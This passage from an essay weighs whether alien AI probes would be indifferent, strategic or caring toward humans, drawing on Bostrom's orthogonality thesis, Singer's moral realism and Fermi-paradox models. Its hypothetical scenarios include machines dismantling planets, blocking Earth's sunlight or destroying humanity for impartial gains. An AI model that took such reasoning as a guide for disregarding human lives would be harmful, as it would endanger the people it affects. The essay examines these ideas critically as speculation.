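This is a claim about *discounting*, or how much less a loss counts because it comes later. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a loss in a hundred years counts for about 37 per cent of the same loss today. For a loss in a million years to count for as much, the rate would have to be ten thousand times lower. A machine that doesn't age could have a rate that low, but giving weight to distant losses doesn't by itself make the threat real, and the machine would also have a million years to improve its defences.

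Lane thinks we could catch up mainly because of AI. If machines on Earth begin to design better machines, our technology might advance much faster than before. But the visitor may have gone through the same process long ago. We could overtake it only if its progress had slowed or stopped, perhaps because it had discovered most of what there is to discover. In that case we might match it, which could still make us dangerous.

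We could also cause trouble for the machines without catching up with them. A single probe near Earth might be vulnerable to weapons that its makers could ignore. Humans who discovered where it came from could broadcast the location, on purpose or by accident, and a stronger civilisation might hear. Lane argues that no civilisation could rule out a more advanced one within range.

These possibilities could be extremely unlikely and still give a machine some reason to watch. If the pulsar machine thought the chance of a human-built rival was one in a million rather than one in a hundred, watching would be worth about a tenth of a pulsar, and whether it watched would depend on the resources required.

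### What watching costs

Lane thinks sending probes would take little effort. A civilisation could launch a few that copy themselves using local materials, so most of the effort would come at the start. Bostrom makes the same point about expansion in general. Once an agent can build one successful self-copying probe, even a small benefit from each new star system might justify launching it.

The machines wouldn't need to watch constantly, either. For most of Earth's history, checking every hundred thousand years would have been enough. Once people were farming and building cities, a cautious watcher would have to check more often than every three hundred years, or it might miss an industrial revolution.

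The probes themselves may be the biggest drawback. Lane argues that an advanced civilisation would avoid founding many colonies, because distant colonies would grow apart and might come to fear and attack one another. But hundreds of thousands of intelligent, armed probes that copied themselves for millions of years could grow apart in the same way, and might become rivals to the civilisation that sent them out to look for rivals. Bostrom notes that even an agent with no rivals might avoid developing technologies that could threaten its own stability. The most cautious machines might therefore watch only their own neighbourhood, and would be watching us only if they happened to start close to Earth.

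Susan Schneider claims that a truly advanced civilisation would probably have no interest in us. If Lane or Vinding is right, that claim is wrong, but such a civilisation might still give our welfare no weight. Unlike concern for us, strategic interest would last only while we were useful or dangerous.

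## Whether great intelligence brings concern for others

Some philosophers think great intelligence would tend to produce real concern for others. A machine might start out with no goal except sorting dust, but if it could plan a journey across the galaxy, perhaps it could also work out that other creatures matter. People who expect indifference usually reject this view, citing the orthogonality thesis.

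### Possible, likely and lasting

Bostrom claims that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at each point. He allows a few exceptions, since a very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

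People use the thesis to support three different claims:

- *Possibility*: a highly intelligent machine that cares about nobody could exist.
- *Likelihood*: most highly intelligent machines would be like that.
- *Stability*: a machine's final goals would stay the same as its intelligence grew.

Bostrom's thesis is only the possibility claim, and he adds in a note that he means logical possibility. That is too weak to support a prediction, because something can be logically possible and still very unlikely.

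Suppose that a share $s$ of alien machines start out indifferent to others, that a share $g$ of these later gain some concern, and that a share $l$ of the rest lose theirs. The share that end up indifferent is

$$s(1-g)+(1-s)\,l$$

If 80 per cent of the machines start out indifferent and none change, 80 per cent end up indifferent. If instead nine in ten of the indifferent ones come to care and none of the others stop caring, only 8 per cent end up indifferent. The possibility claim is compatible with both results. Anyone who expects indifference needs the likelihood claim to put a value on $s$, and something like the stability claim to argue that $g$ is low.

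Bostrom gives a reason to think $s$ is high. He expects it to be easier to build an AI that only wants to count the grains of sand on a beach than one with human-like values. Davis (2015), in *Ethical guidelines for a superintelligence*, disputes that ethical behaviour is an especially difficult problem for AI research. Even if Bostrom is right, makers don't usually choose a machine's purpose because it is easy to program, and the makers of an interstellar probe may have had centuries to solve the harder problem. But if they tried and failed, their machine might have a goal they never intended.

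The makers' nature also matters if the machine inherited any of it. Bostrom thinks a machine that began as a detailed copy of a living brain might inherit the original's motives. It might then care about others from the start, though perhaps only about its makers' species.

A machine that started out caring would also go on caring, so the stability claim doesn't by itself favour indifference. Bostrom also lists situations in which an agent would have a reason to change its final goals. One is when part of a goal takes up more storage than it is worth. A probe with little storage that never expected to encounter living things might delete the part of its goals that covered them. Another is when the agent has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion.

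### Moral truths and those who grasp them

*Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. The philosopher Peter Singer explains how he came to accept a version of it in the Future of Life Institute's *On Becoming a Moral Realist with Peter Singer* (2018). With one further premise, his view leads to an argument that alien machines would care about us:

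1. There are moral truths that good enough reasoners can discover, much as they discover mathematical truths.
2. One of them is that similar interests deserve similar weight, whoever has them.
3. Anyone who fully grasps this truth is moved to act on it.
4. An alien machine that could reach us would be a good enough reasoner.
5. Therefore it would give our interests some weight.

Singer once agreed with his Oxford teacher R. M. Hare that words such as "ought" commit speakers to judgements that apply to everyone alike. But it bothered Singer that people who disliked the results could stop using the words. An alien machine might never have had such words. Singer wanted a requirement of reason itself, and came to think that the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had found several. One of Sidgwick's axioms is that no moment of our existence matters more than another in itself, and another is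 the claim about similar interests in the argument above.

Singer argues that giving strangers the same weight as yourself is a truth of reason, because evolution doesn't explain the idea well. Acting on it seems a poor way to survive and reproduce, yet thinkers in many cultures and periods have arrived at some form of it. He compares it with higher mathematics, which people discovered using an ability that evolved to solve practical problems. He thinks beings who evolved in another galaxy could discover the same moral truths, though he doesn't claim to be certain.

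However, the thinkers who converged on the idea of equal concern for everyone were all human. Natural selection can explain why people feel sympathy for a few others, and a person who feels it can arrive at equal concern by asking why strangers should be any different. A machine that had never felt sympathy could be just as consistent by giving no weight to anyone.

*Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (Dung, 2024) discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the twentieth century's great scientists and intellectuals supported the Nazis. Perhaps, then, intelligence helps people see moral truths. But the Nazis drove many of the best scientists out of Germany for being Jewish, and people don't need special moral insight to oppose a government that persecutes them. Two Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were enthusiastic Nazis.

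Even if there are moral truths and an alien machine knows them, it might not act on them. Many people who think factory farming is wrong still buy factory-farmed chicken. Singer himself doesn't accept that understanding always leads to action. He says that some aliens might follow his argument, agree with it, and eat us anyway because they love the taste.

The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone never motivate anyone, because action also requires a desire. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* compares the orthogonality thesis to his view that reason and morality are independent. If Hume was right, a machine could know every moral truth and have no desire to act on any of them. Bostrom's thesis could still hold if Hume was wrong and some beliefs can motivate by themselves. A strong enough desire for something else could override those beliefs, or a very intelligent machine might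 never form them. It might even work so differently from us that it has nothing we would recognise as a belief or a desire.

Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality in a fuller sense. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, whose work helped to change Singer's mind. A man cares about his future pain normally, except when it will fall on a Tuesday, when he doesn't care about it at all. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning and could arrange his whole life so that his suffering falls on Tuesdays. Likewise, a machine could be superb at reaching its goals while lacking whatever faculty lets people appreciate moral facts.

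This defence works partly because Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly. An alien spacecraft would show that its builder was good at engineering and planning, but the builder might also be good at moral reflection. The philosophers Müller and Cannon argue that even humans can ask whether their goals are reasonable and defensible, so a superintelligence should be able to do so too.

Dung accepts that a machine might be able to change its final goals but, like Bostrom, he expects it to keep them, because changing them would rarely help achieve them. For example, a machine whose final goal is to sort dust could conclude that human lives matter morally and also see that acting on this conclusion would leave less dust sorted.

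Dung assumes that the machine judges every change by the goals it already has. According to *moral internalism*, which Dung rejects as an objection to the thesis, a moral judgement necessarily provides some motivation by itself. If internalism is true, a machine that sincerely judged that our lives mattered would have some motive to spare us, whether or not sparing us helped with the dust. That motive could be very weak. It could still be enough if sparing us required almost nothing, but probably not if we were seriously in the way.

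Makers could avoid this dispute by building a machine whose goal is to do what is right and leaving it to work out what that is. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* claims that a superintelligence could surpass humans at ethics, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking, but that its designers would choose its original motivations. If they gave it the goal of doing what is right, its moral discoveries would change its behaviour. Its concern for us would then depend both on its intelligence and on its makers having cared about morality.

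### Outliving one's own weapons

Another argument for kindly aliens needs no moral truths. The astronomer Carl Sagan helped to popularise it, and Jill Tarter's reply to Stephen Hawking was a version of it:

1. A civilisation that can travel between the stars can also destroy itself.
2. If it keeps fighting wars with that much power, it eventually will.
3. Visitors would probably come from a very old civilisation.
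4. Therefore their civilisation has probably become peaceful.
5. A civilisation that is peaceful at home would also treat outsiders well.

We can infer fairly confidently that an old civilisation has made itself safe. If war gave a civilisation a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying itself each year, its chance of lasting 10,000 years would be about one in 22,000. A civilisation that has lasted much longer has very probably reduced the risk, or never faced it.

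But it could have done so without becoming kind. In Centauri Dreams' *SETI and Altruism* (2020), the science writer Keith Cooper imagines a planet at peace because a dictatorship like the one in *1984* controls everyone. A civilisation could also spread to so many stars that no single war could destroy it.

Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, expects advanced AI to end in a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. He cites an estimate that this would happen within forty years of AI becoming superintelligent. A singleton has no rivals at home, so it could last a billion years without learning to cooperate with anyone.

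The weakest step in the argument is from a civilisation being at peace with itself to it being kind to others. Cooper points out that a xenophobic civilisation could be at peace with itself and hostile to life on every other planet. Evolved care for relatives wouldn't extend to us either. Animals also help others who may return the favour, but Cooper argues that between stars this might take thousands of years. He was asking why aliens would bother to send us signals. A machine already in the solar system wouldn't have to wait so long, though it isn't clear what we could do for it.

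Baum and colleagues offer an ecological version of the argument. If civilisations that grow exponentially use up their surroundings and collapse, the survivors will tend to be those that learned restraint, and they may have no need to consume our planet. But a civilisation's survival doesn't tell us why it restrained itself. A landowner can preserve a forest because she wants timber next year too, or because she values the forest for itself. Baum and colleagues also allow that a civilisation could expand as fast as its resources sustainably permitted. It would then probably use up Earth and destroy us if we got in its way.

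Naudé uses game theory to argue that civilisations would not cooperate. In one of his games, aliens who have discovered Earth can either strike or do nothing, and if they do nothing, Earth can strike them. A civilisation that strikes gets a positive payoff for removing a threat, the one it destroys gets −1, and both get 0 if there is peace. The aliens should therefore strike first. But this result depends on the payoffs Naudé chose. If both sides valued peaceful contact more than removing the threat, neither would attack. The game also assumes that Earth could destroy the aliens, which humans are nowhere near able to do.

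A machine might be kinder to weaker beings if it feared stronger ones. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) suggests that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) might treat its inferiors as it hopes a superior successor will treat it. He calls this "recurprocity". An alien machine could reason the same way if it thought there might be stronger machines in the galaxy.

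A machine's hope that stronger machines will treat it well gives it a reason to be kind to us only if its kindness makes good treatment more likely. It might do so if the stronger machines could see how it behaved towards us, but this strategic reason for restraint would disappear when they weren't watching. However, Bostrom notes that an agent whose goals are visible to others may benefit from actually changing them. For example, it might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that others can trust it. A machine might likewise adopt sparing weaker species as a final goal if stronger machines could inspect its goals and cared whether it had this one. It would then have some real concern for us, though acquired for selfish reasons.

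### When impartial concern counts against us

Even if alien machines came to care about everyone, this might not be good for humans. Baum and colleagues distinguish *selfish* from *universalist* aliens. Selfish aliens value only what is their own, such as their lives and welfare, as an end in itself. Universalist aliens value something, such as welfare, equally whether it is theirs or ours.

People tend to associate universalism with peace. Baum and colleagues think this is because human populations are so similar that avoiding conflict makes nearly everyone happier. Aliens could be so different from us that universalism leads to conflict instead.

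Suppose a universalist machine wants as many happy lives as possible. It calculates that the resources keeping eight billion humans alive could instead support a hundred billion small, contented minds. If it gives each human the same weight as each of those minds, they outweigh us by more than twelve to one. This is compatible with the moral truth that Singer thinks aliens could discover, because the machine counts our interests equally with everyone else's. Singer is willing to apply impartiality against his own species, and in Conversations with Tyler's *Peter Singer on Utilitarianism, Influence, and Controversial Ideas*, he discusses why he might side with aliens over humans.

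The machine in this example counts our deaths as a loss but thinks the gain is larger, so it isn't indifferent to us. The solar system contains plenty of matter that nobody lives on, and a machine that valued our lives should use Jupiter and the asteroids before it used us. It would have to choose between us and the other minds only if it had run out of everything else or needed something that only Earth had.

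Spare matter would not help if the machine saw us as a danger to others. Baum and colleagues consider universalists who value civilisations for their own sake. They would normally want ours to continue, but they might notice how fast we are expanding and how many species we have already destroyed. If they thought we would destroy other civilisations and couldn't be persuaded to change, they might destroy us first. They would have reason to act early, before we spread and became harder to stop. Greenhouse gases are already changing the light that Earth sends into space, so aliens might be able to detect our expansion from a distance.

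Some humans already argue along similar lines. Baum and colleagues mention people who value ecosystems for their own sake and conclude that it would be better if there were far fewer humans, or none. A universalist could also value something that has little to do with our welfare, such as beauty, in which case it might care about our paintings without caring about the people who made them.

Selfish aliens wouldn't necessarily harm us. They might want to sell us things or keep us as pets. Shklovskii and Sagan repeated the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's remark that people keep sea lions partly because the animals can balance a ball on their noses, and suggested that humans might unknowingly have some equally rare talent. Aliens who valued that talent would have a reason to keep us alive, even if we didn't enjoy performing.

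A universalist would also have to decide whether humans have the kind of interests it values. In Nautilus' *Do Aliens Have Inalienable Rights?* (2017), Singer argues that equal amounts of suffering are equally bad whatever planet the sufferer comes from. When we can't tell whether a being suffers, he would still count its interests, but discount them for the uncertainty. He was writing about how humans should treat aliens, but an alien machine could apply the same rule to us. If it thought there was only a one in ten chance that humans feel pain, it might give our pain a tenth of the weight it gave to pain it was sure of.

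Susan Schneider suggests that a conscious machine might use its own experiences to recognise ours. Singer says we judge whether animals suffer partly by comparing their nervous systems and behaviour with ours, and that our common ancestry makes the comparison more reliable. The comparison is harder with an octopus, because our last common ancestor with it was a worm-like creature that lived 600 million years ago. An alien machine would share no ancestor with us and have no nervous system like ours. If it also had no experiences, it would have none to compare with ours. It could accept that similar interests deserve similar weight and still conclude that we have no interests.

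Singer gives one reason to hope that an outsider would judge us fairly. He asks his students whether it would have been right for scientists to kill and dissect E.T., the alien in Steven Spielberg's film, and they all say no. He thinks this is partly because E.T. has feelings similar to ours and partly because humans have no history of eating his kind. An alien machine would have no history of farming humans, so it might be less biased about us than we are about pigs. But it might not recognise our feelings as easily as Singer's students recognised E.T.'s.

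### What AI on Earth can tell us

Some writers argue from AI on Earth to AI elsewhere, but they rely mainly on what they expect AI to become, so their arguments do little to test whether intelligence brings concern for others. Naudé assumes that the path of AI on Earth isn't special. He argues that if AI here is likely to become superintelligent and spread through the galaxy, the same has probably happened on other planets. He adds that there is no obvious way to align an alien AI's interests with ours, even if we learn to align our own AI.

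His conclusion about alien values doesn't follow from this. An alien machine's goals wouldn't be dangerous just because we couldn't choose them, since its makers might have chosen well. However, if building in the right values is as hard as many AI researchers fear, alien makers may have struggled with it too. We might then learn little about what they cared about from their machine's goals.

Van Belle reasons in the other direction. He asks readers to imagine alien ships due to arrive in 2040, and calls the emergence of a sentient AI on Earth an "almost perfectly analogue situation". He proposes eight moral principles that a superior mind might hold. He has low confidence that morality rises with consciousness, because power can corrupt and a powerful AI need not be very conscious. He has high confidence that, rather than converging, superior minds would differ more in their morality than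 humans do, and that the worst could be more malicious than we can imagine and the best could be better. He acknowledges that no empirical evidence supports the list and that his confidence levels are subjective.

Humans choose what an AI on Earth learns from and is rewarded for, and Van Belle himself notes that these early decisions may shape its morality. Nobody on Earth had that influence over an alien machine, so the analogy between the two arrivals fails on the point that matters most for values.

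For the same reason, today's chatbots are weak evidence about alien machines. They learn from human writing, much of it about kindness, fairness and grief, and companies also train them to be helpful and considerate. If a more capable chatbot expresses more concern for people, it may just be better at learning what its makers wanted. A chatbot's threats are also weak evidence of what machines are naturally like, because human writing is full of threats too, including in stories about murderous computers. And because many chatbots learn from similar texts, a hundred of them wouldn't amount to a hundred independent tests.

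A better test would be a machine that had learned nothing from humans. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, came close in 2017, when it learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It became much stronger than any human player and showed no sign of concern for its opponents. But it represented only positions on a board, so it could not have discovered that its opponents had feelings. A real test would need a machine that understood other minds, had not learned its values from people, and could change its goals. If several such machines came to care about others as they grew more capable, that would be some evidence for moral convergence.

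Dung tentatively thinks the orthogonality thesis would hold for a superintelligence built with methods close to today's, especially *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error to get more reward. Such methods could be common, since many kinds of engineer might think of rewarding a machine for doing what they want. If alien makers used these methods, what their machine cared about would depend heavily on what they had rewarded.

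## What silence and an untouched Earth say about motives

The state of the Solar System counts against the view that alien machines would be indifferent to us. If instrumental convergence is right, machines with almost any goal would have some use for more matter and energy, and indifferent machines would have no reason to leave the planets alone for our sake. Yet Mercury and the asteroids have not been dismantled, and sunlight still reaches Earth.

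A machine that cared about us, or wanted to study us, would have a motive for leaving things as they are. An untouched Earth may therefore suggest that any machines nearby are probably interested in us, depending on how easily machines could have got here and whether indifferent ones would use up what they found.

### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how a civilisation not far ahead of ours could send probes to every galaxy it could ever reach. To supply the energy, automated machines would mine Mercury, turn the material into solar collectors, and put these in orbit around the Sun to power more mining. The process would start with one square kilometre of solar panels, and each batch of material would take five years to process and put in place. Because each batch would add power for mining, Mercury would be gone in about 31 years,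 with most of it disappearing in the last four.

The result is a *Dyson swarm*, a cloud of collectors that captures most of a star's light. Launching the probes then takes little of that energy. In one design, a fusion rocket slows a 30-gram self-copying machine from 80 per cent of the speed of light on arrival. Sending two such probes to each of 762 million galaxies would use about six hours of the Sun's output. If the self-copying machine had to weigh 500 tonnes, the launches would take about 11,400 years, which is short compared with the age of a galaxy.

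Armstrong and Sandberg then calculated the reverse, how many galaxies could have sent probes that reached us by now. If the probes set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light, they could have come from about 2.6 million galaxies. If they set out five billion years ago at 99 per cent of the speed of light, the number is 388 million. So anyone who explains the absence of ambitious machines by saying that none arose in our galaxy also has to explain why none came from the others.

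None of this technology exists yet, and the weakest assumptions are about rocket efficiency and the dust between galaxies. Ten times as much dangerous dust would make travel beyond our local group of galaxies hard, but machines from our own galaxy would still have had plenty of time to get here.

Not all alien machines would come for raw materials. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that some groups would leave to escape their rulers, and that the rulers might send "police probes" ahead to stop them. A civilisation might also occupy other galaxies just to keep rivals from using them. Such probes could stay in a planetary system forever and barely alter it. Many different goals could therefore bring a machine here, but not all would lead it to dismantle the solar system.

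### Loud aliens

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson, Martin and colleagues describe what the universe would look like if some civilisations did take nearly everything. *Loud* aliens expand fast, last a long time and visibly change the regions they control, and all others are *quiet*.

Their argument starts from how early humans seem to have appeared. Suppose that life has to pass through $n$ very unlikely steps before it can produce an advanced civilisation. The chance that it has done so by time $t$ is then proportional to

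$$t^{\,n}$$

With their middle estimate of six steps, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely. Most stars will outlast the Sun, some living about two thousand times as long, so most civilisations should appear long after ours. Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by arguing that loud aliens will eventually fill the universe and prevent species like ours from evolving in the regions they hold, so such a species has to appear before the aliens arrive.

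"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that loud aliens already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, and that each loud civilisation will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. We could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

Loud aliens could fill almost half the universe without our seeing them if they expand fast enough. Hanson and colleagues infer that they must expand at more than half the speed of light. At such speeds, the aliens already occupy most of the places from which anyone could see them. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, a civilisation that starts a billion light-years away and spreads at 80 per cent of the speed of light would arrive only 250 million years after its first light. At 10 per cent, observers here would have nine billion years to see it coming.

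On this model, the Solar System is untouched because loud machines haven't reached it yet, so its condition is no evidence of whether they would care about us. The model also makes quiet neighbours unlikely. If loud civilisations develop from quiet ones, quiet ones would have to outnumber them by more than 10,000 to 1 for even one other civilisation to have existed in our galaxy before now.

Hanson and colleagues think individual motives mostly don't matter, because whoever expands fastest ends up with most of the space. In earlier work, Hanson argued that colonists who spread in short hops would evolve towards rapid expansion and leave nothing useful behind. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that probes could go almost directly to their final destinations, in as few as two steps. With so few generations, greedier machines would have little chance to evolve. A machine that came here directly could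 still have its makers' goals, whereas one descended from thousands of generations of colonists would more likely be after resources.

### Wanting less, or wanting it later

An indifferent machine might leave the Solar System alone because its goal requires few resources. It could have a goal that it can finish, such as listening to one star until that star dies. But this explains why nobody has used the matter here only if every machine within reach has modest goals, since a single ambitious one could have taken it. The zoo hypothesis has the same weakness, because it fails if anyone within reach doesn't go along with leaving us alone.

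The machines might also prefer to live somewhere colder. Computers have to erase information, if only to correct their errors, and *Landauer's limit* sets the least energy $E$ that it takes to erase one bit at temperature $T$:

$$E = kT\ln 2$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. A computer as cold as the background radiation of space, about 3 degrees above absolute zero, could in principle erase a hundred times as many bits with the same energy as one at room temperature. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, cite earlier work by Ćirković and Robert Bradbury for the point that almost any number of civilisations could hide in the galaxy's halo, the sparse region around its disc, if they used hardly any energy. Machines out there might never come near a warm planet, though a hungry one could still send for its matter.

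Sandberg and colleagues themselves suggest that the machines are waiting for the universe to get colder. They call this *aestivation*, after the way some animals sleep through a hot summer. As the universe expands, its background radiation cools, and in about 1.4 trillion years the temperature will reach a minimum of less than a trillionth of a trillionth of a degree. A given amount of energy would then power about $10^{30}$ times as much computation as it does now. Earth's mass alone, converted to energy then, could power more computation than the entire observable universe could today.

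A machine that wanted as much computation as possible would therefore take control of a large region and then go dormant. It wouldn't need to put out the stars in the meantime, because an average star turns less than a tenth of a per cent of its mass into light over its lifetime. Such a machine could leave the Sun shining for now even if it were greedy and completely indifferent to us.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that the machines would not yet gain anything by waiting. Erasing a bit means moving disorder somewhere else, and Sandberg and colleagues assume that the disorder has to go into the background radiation. But a machine could use anything that isn't yet at an even temperature. For example, an engine running on the temperature difference between a hot tank and a cold tank can erase bits and push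 the disorder into the cold tank. The number of bits it can erase before the tanks reach the same temperature doesn't depend on how cold space is.

The universe today is full of such differences. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilisation has no reason to wait before it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every difference in it. They add that the cooling of space is a further reason to seize matter now, including matter that would otherwise be useless. Their model leaves out some features of an expanding universe, and they accept that these could undermine both sides of the argument. But if they are right, a machine that seeks resources has no physical reason to put off using the Solar System, and we still have to explain why it is untouched.

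### Quiet probes and bored explorers

Perhaps machines do spread, but use so few resources that nobody notices. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) argues that even an advanced civilisation with no wish for an empire would want to keep copies of its knowledge around other stars, because an asteroid or its own technology could ruin a single planet. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher who used AI tools to help draft it.

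He estimates that a 10-kilogram probe moving at 1 per cent of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy, roughly what sunlight delivers to a square kilometre of space near Earth in nine hours. In 10,000 years, a civilisation that launched one probe a year could send one to each of the 10,000 or so star systems within 100 light-years. If each probe then built two or three more, there could be between a million and a billion of them within a few million years. The probes would hibernate for long periods, copy themselves only within strict limits, and perhaps avoid landing on planets with life.

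The astrophysicist Sergey Popov has argued that rational AI would see no point in expanding across the galaxy for prestige or romance. Ivliev agrees about prestige but replies that what is rational depends on the goal, and that backups make sense for anything that wants its knowledge to survive. Expansion for this purpose fits well with indifference to humans, because a probe that came here to store an archive would need a quiet place and a little sunlight, and it wouldn't matter to the probe whether anyone lived on Earth.

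Ivliev concludes that such civilisations probably never arose within reach of us, because even quiet probes should have left something in the Solar System. But he calls searches for alien artefacts underdeveloped, so their failure to find anything is weak evidence. An infrared survey found no obvious case of a galaxy whose inhabitants use most of its starlight, but such a survey couldn't detect a dead 10-kilogram probe on an asteroid.

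Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, offers a more mundane explanation. He supposes that every civilisation's technology stops improving at a level not far above ours, so nobody can build a Dyson swarm, or nobody needs one. Civilisations can still send slow probes, but they lose interest after meeting enough others at the same level. Eventually, their fear that self-copying probes might turn dangerous outweighs their curiosity, and they stop sending them.

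In Corbet's example, the galaxy has 100,000 civilisations, and each stops exploring after meeting 100 others. With probes spreading at a thousandth of the speed of light, this takes about 1.85 million years, and each civilisation explores about 0.1 per cent of the galaxy. Together they would explore the average place a hundred times, so many of them should have come through our neighbourhood. Corbet's account could still explain their absence if civilisations picked up one another's radio leakage first and never sent probes.

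If Corbet is right, aliens would find us less interesting than they find one another, because life like ours would be common and our technology hasn't reached the level where he thinks progress stops. But losing interest would stop only those who explore out of curiosity, not a machine that wanted metal, so the limit on technology would have to be the main reason such machines haven't reached Earth. He says the weakest part of his argument is that it needs either enough civilisations to halt exploration or none that want to send self-copying probes.

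### What the untouched planets rule out

We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much the state of the Solar System should change our view of a nearby machine's motives. Suppose a machine is within reach of us, and we start by treating three kinds of machine as equally likely. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

| Kind of machine | Starting probability | Chance that it would leave the system looking untouched | Probability afterwards |
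|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent and hungry for resources | 1/3 | 0.01 | 0.6% |
| Indifferent and quiet | 1/3 | 0.9 | 49.7% |
| Hidden watcher | 1/3 | 0.9 | 49.7% |

To get the last column, multiply each starting probability by the chance next to it, then divide by the total for all three. For the hungry machine, this comes to

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.9+0.9}\approx 0.006$$

An untouched solar system nearly rules out an indifferent machine that would consume its resources. The other two possibilities remain equally likely, because we would expect an untouched system both from a machine hiding to watch us and from one with no use for anything here. The total probability of indifference falls from two-thirds to about half, only because the resource-consuming machine has been nearly eliminated.

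The result for the hungry machine depends heavily on the 0.01 chance that it would leave the system untouched. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that such machines might be asleep. If half of them were, that chance would be at least 0.5, and the hungry machine's probability would be about 22 per cent. The table also leaves out the possibility that no machine is within reach. If we add this as a fourth option with the same starting odds, and assume that the system would then certainly be untouched, its probability is about 36 per cent, only slightly higher than that of each quiet option.

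The 0.01 has a deeper difficulty, because if hungry machines had taken the Solar System a billion years ago, humans would not exist to notice. Suppose the machines take 99 systems in every 100 before intelligent life can evolve there. Every species that does evolve will still find its own system untouched. Some people would say that humans therefore learn nothing from finding theirs untouched, and that the probability of the hungry machine should stay at about one in three.

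Others would say that our existence is itself the evidence, because we would have been a hundred times less likely to exist if resource-hungry machines were around. The table is based on this view, but philosophers haven't settled the question. Both sides can accept that nobody has taken the planets apart since humans evolved, though 300,000 years is a short time on this scale.

### What an indifferent machine could do to us

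A machine seeking energy could kill us without coming near Earth. If it built a Dyson swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun, the solar collectors would block Earth's sunlight. Earth might still receive some of their waste heat, but plants could not grow, and nearly all animals, including humans, would starve.

Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so the machine could save us by leaving a small gap in the swarm. A machine that cared about humans even slightly would probably do this, while one that didn't care would have a reason to only if the gap served some other goal. Whether the machine cares about us at all could therefore matter more to us than how much it cares.

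How worried we should be depends on where the machine is. If loud aliens are at least 200 million years away, as Hanson and colleagues estimate, the chance that they arrive in any particular century is tiny. If a machine is already in the Solar System, it would help to know how long it has been here. A machine that has left Mercury untouched for a million years evidently doesn't want it yet. But if the machine arrived twenty years ago, it might already have started dismantling Mercury, since most of the planet would still be there on Armstrong and Sandberg's timetable.

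The danger from a sleeping machine would depend on what humans did. Sandberg and colleagues expect such machines to leave guards that stop anyone from wasting the matter the machines are saving, perhaps by banning self-copying probes. The guards might ignore a species that stays on one planet. If we began to spread, an indifferent guard could destroy our probes or us, and it would have no reason to destroy only the probes unless that was less trouble.

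A quiet machine could also become dangerous by accident, if damage removed the limits on how often it copied itself. Corbet's explorers give up partly because they fear this. Armstrong and Sandberg, like Lane, take our survival as some evidence against probes that wipe out young civilisations. But the difficulty with the 0.01 applies here too, since any species able to consider the question must have escaped such probes.

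### Who would come to a living planet?

If humans found an alien probe in the Solar System, its presence would be a clue to what it was looking for. Machines that come here might be interested in life even if most alien machines are not.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are ten million probes. One in a thousand is looking for living planets, and each of these has a 50 per cent chance of reaching Earth. The rest have other purposes, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching Earth. About 5,000 of the 10,000 probes looking for life would then get here, along with about 1,000 of the other 9,990,000. Although only one probe in a thousand is looking for life, a probe found here would be about five times as likely to be looking for it as not.

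The number of machines in the galaxy that are indifferent to life is therefore a poor guide to what a machine near Earth would want. But under different assumptions, most machines near Earth could easily be here for reasons other than life. Suppose that another one in a thousand are self-copying probes that visit every star. All 10,000 would come here, twice as many as the life-seekers, so a probe found near Earth would have less than a one in three chance of being here for the life. And if living planets are as common as Corbet thinks, a life-seeker would have so many to choose from that its chance of picking ours might be far below 50 per cent.

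Even a probe that came to study life might not have come for humans. Oxygen in Earth's atmosphere has been a sign of life for about two billion years. If a probe looking for life was equally likely to arrive at any time in that period, the chance that it arrived after humans appeared is about 1 in 7,000. A probe that arrived earlier could not have chosen Earth because of us, though it might have noticed us since if it still works.

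An alien machine studying life on Earth would not necessarily study humans. It might want to know how cells store information, or whether life here shares an origin with life elsewhere, and it could learn either just as well from bacteria as from humans. Humans make up only about one ten-thousandth of the life on Earth by weight, and most of the rest is plants.

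## How far goals can be read from behaviour

A probe near Earth could be interested in people, in bacteria or in nothing here. If it never explained itself, humans would have to infer its interests from its behaviour.

Suppose astronomers find a dark object about the size of a bus. It orbits the Sun once a year, and in forty years of tracking it has stayed within 40 million kilometres of Earth. It sends no signals, and nobody has seen it fire an engine. A few known asteroids stay near Earth in this way, because gravity alone can hold an object in such an orbit for centuries. But this object has flat metal sides and doesn't match any spacecraft humans have launched. Forty years is a generous amount of data, since real interstellar objects have passed through the solar system much faster.

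At least three accounts of its goals fit everything on record:

- It is a *watcher*, which stays close in order to study life on Earth.
- It is a *tenant*, which wants the orbit for its steady sunlight and low fuel needs, and has no interest in the planet next door.
- It is a *wreck*, which has no goals because it stopped working long ago.

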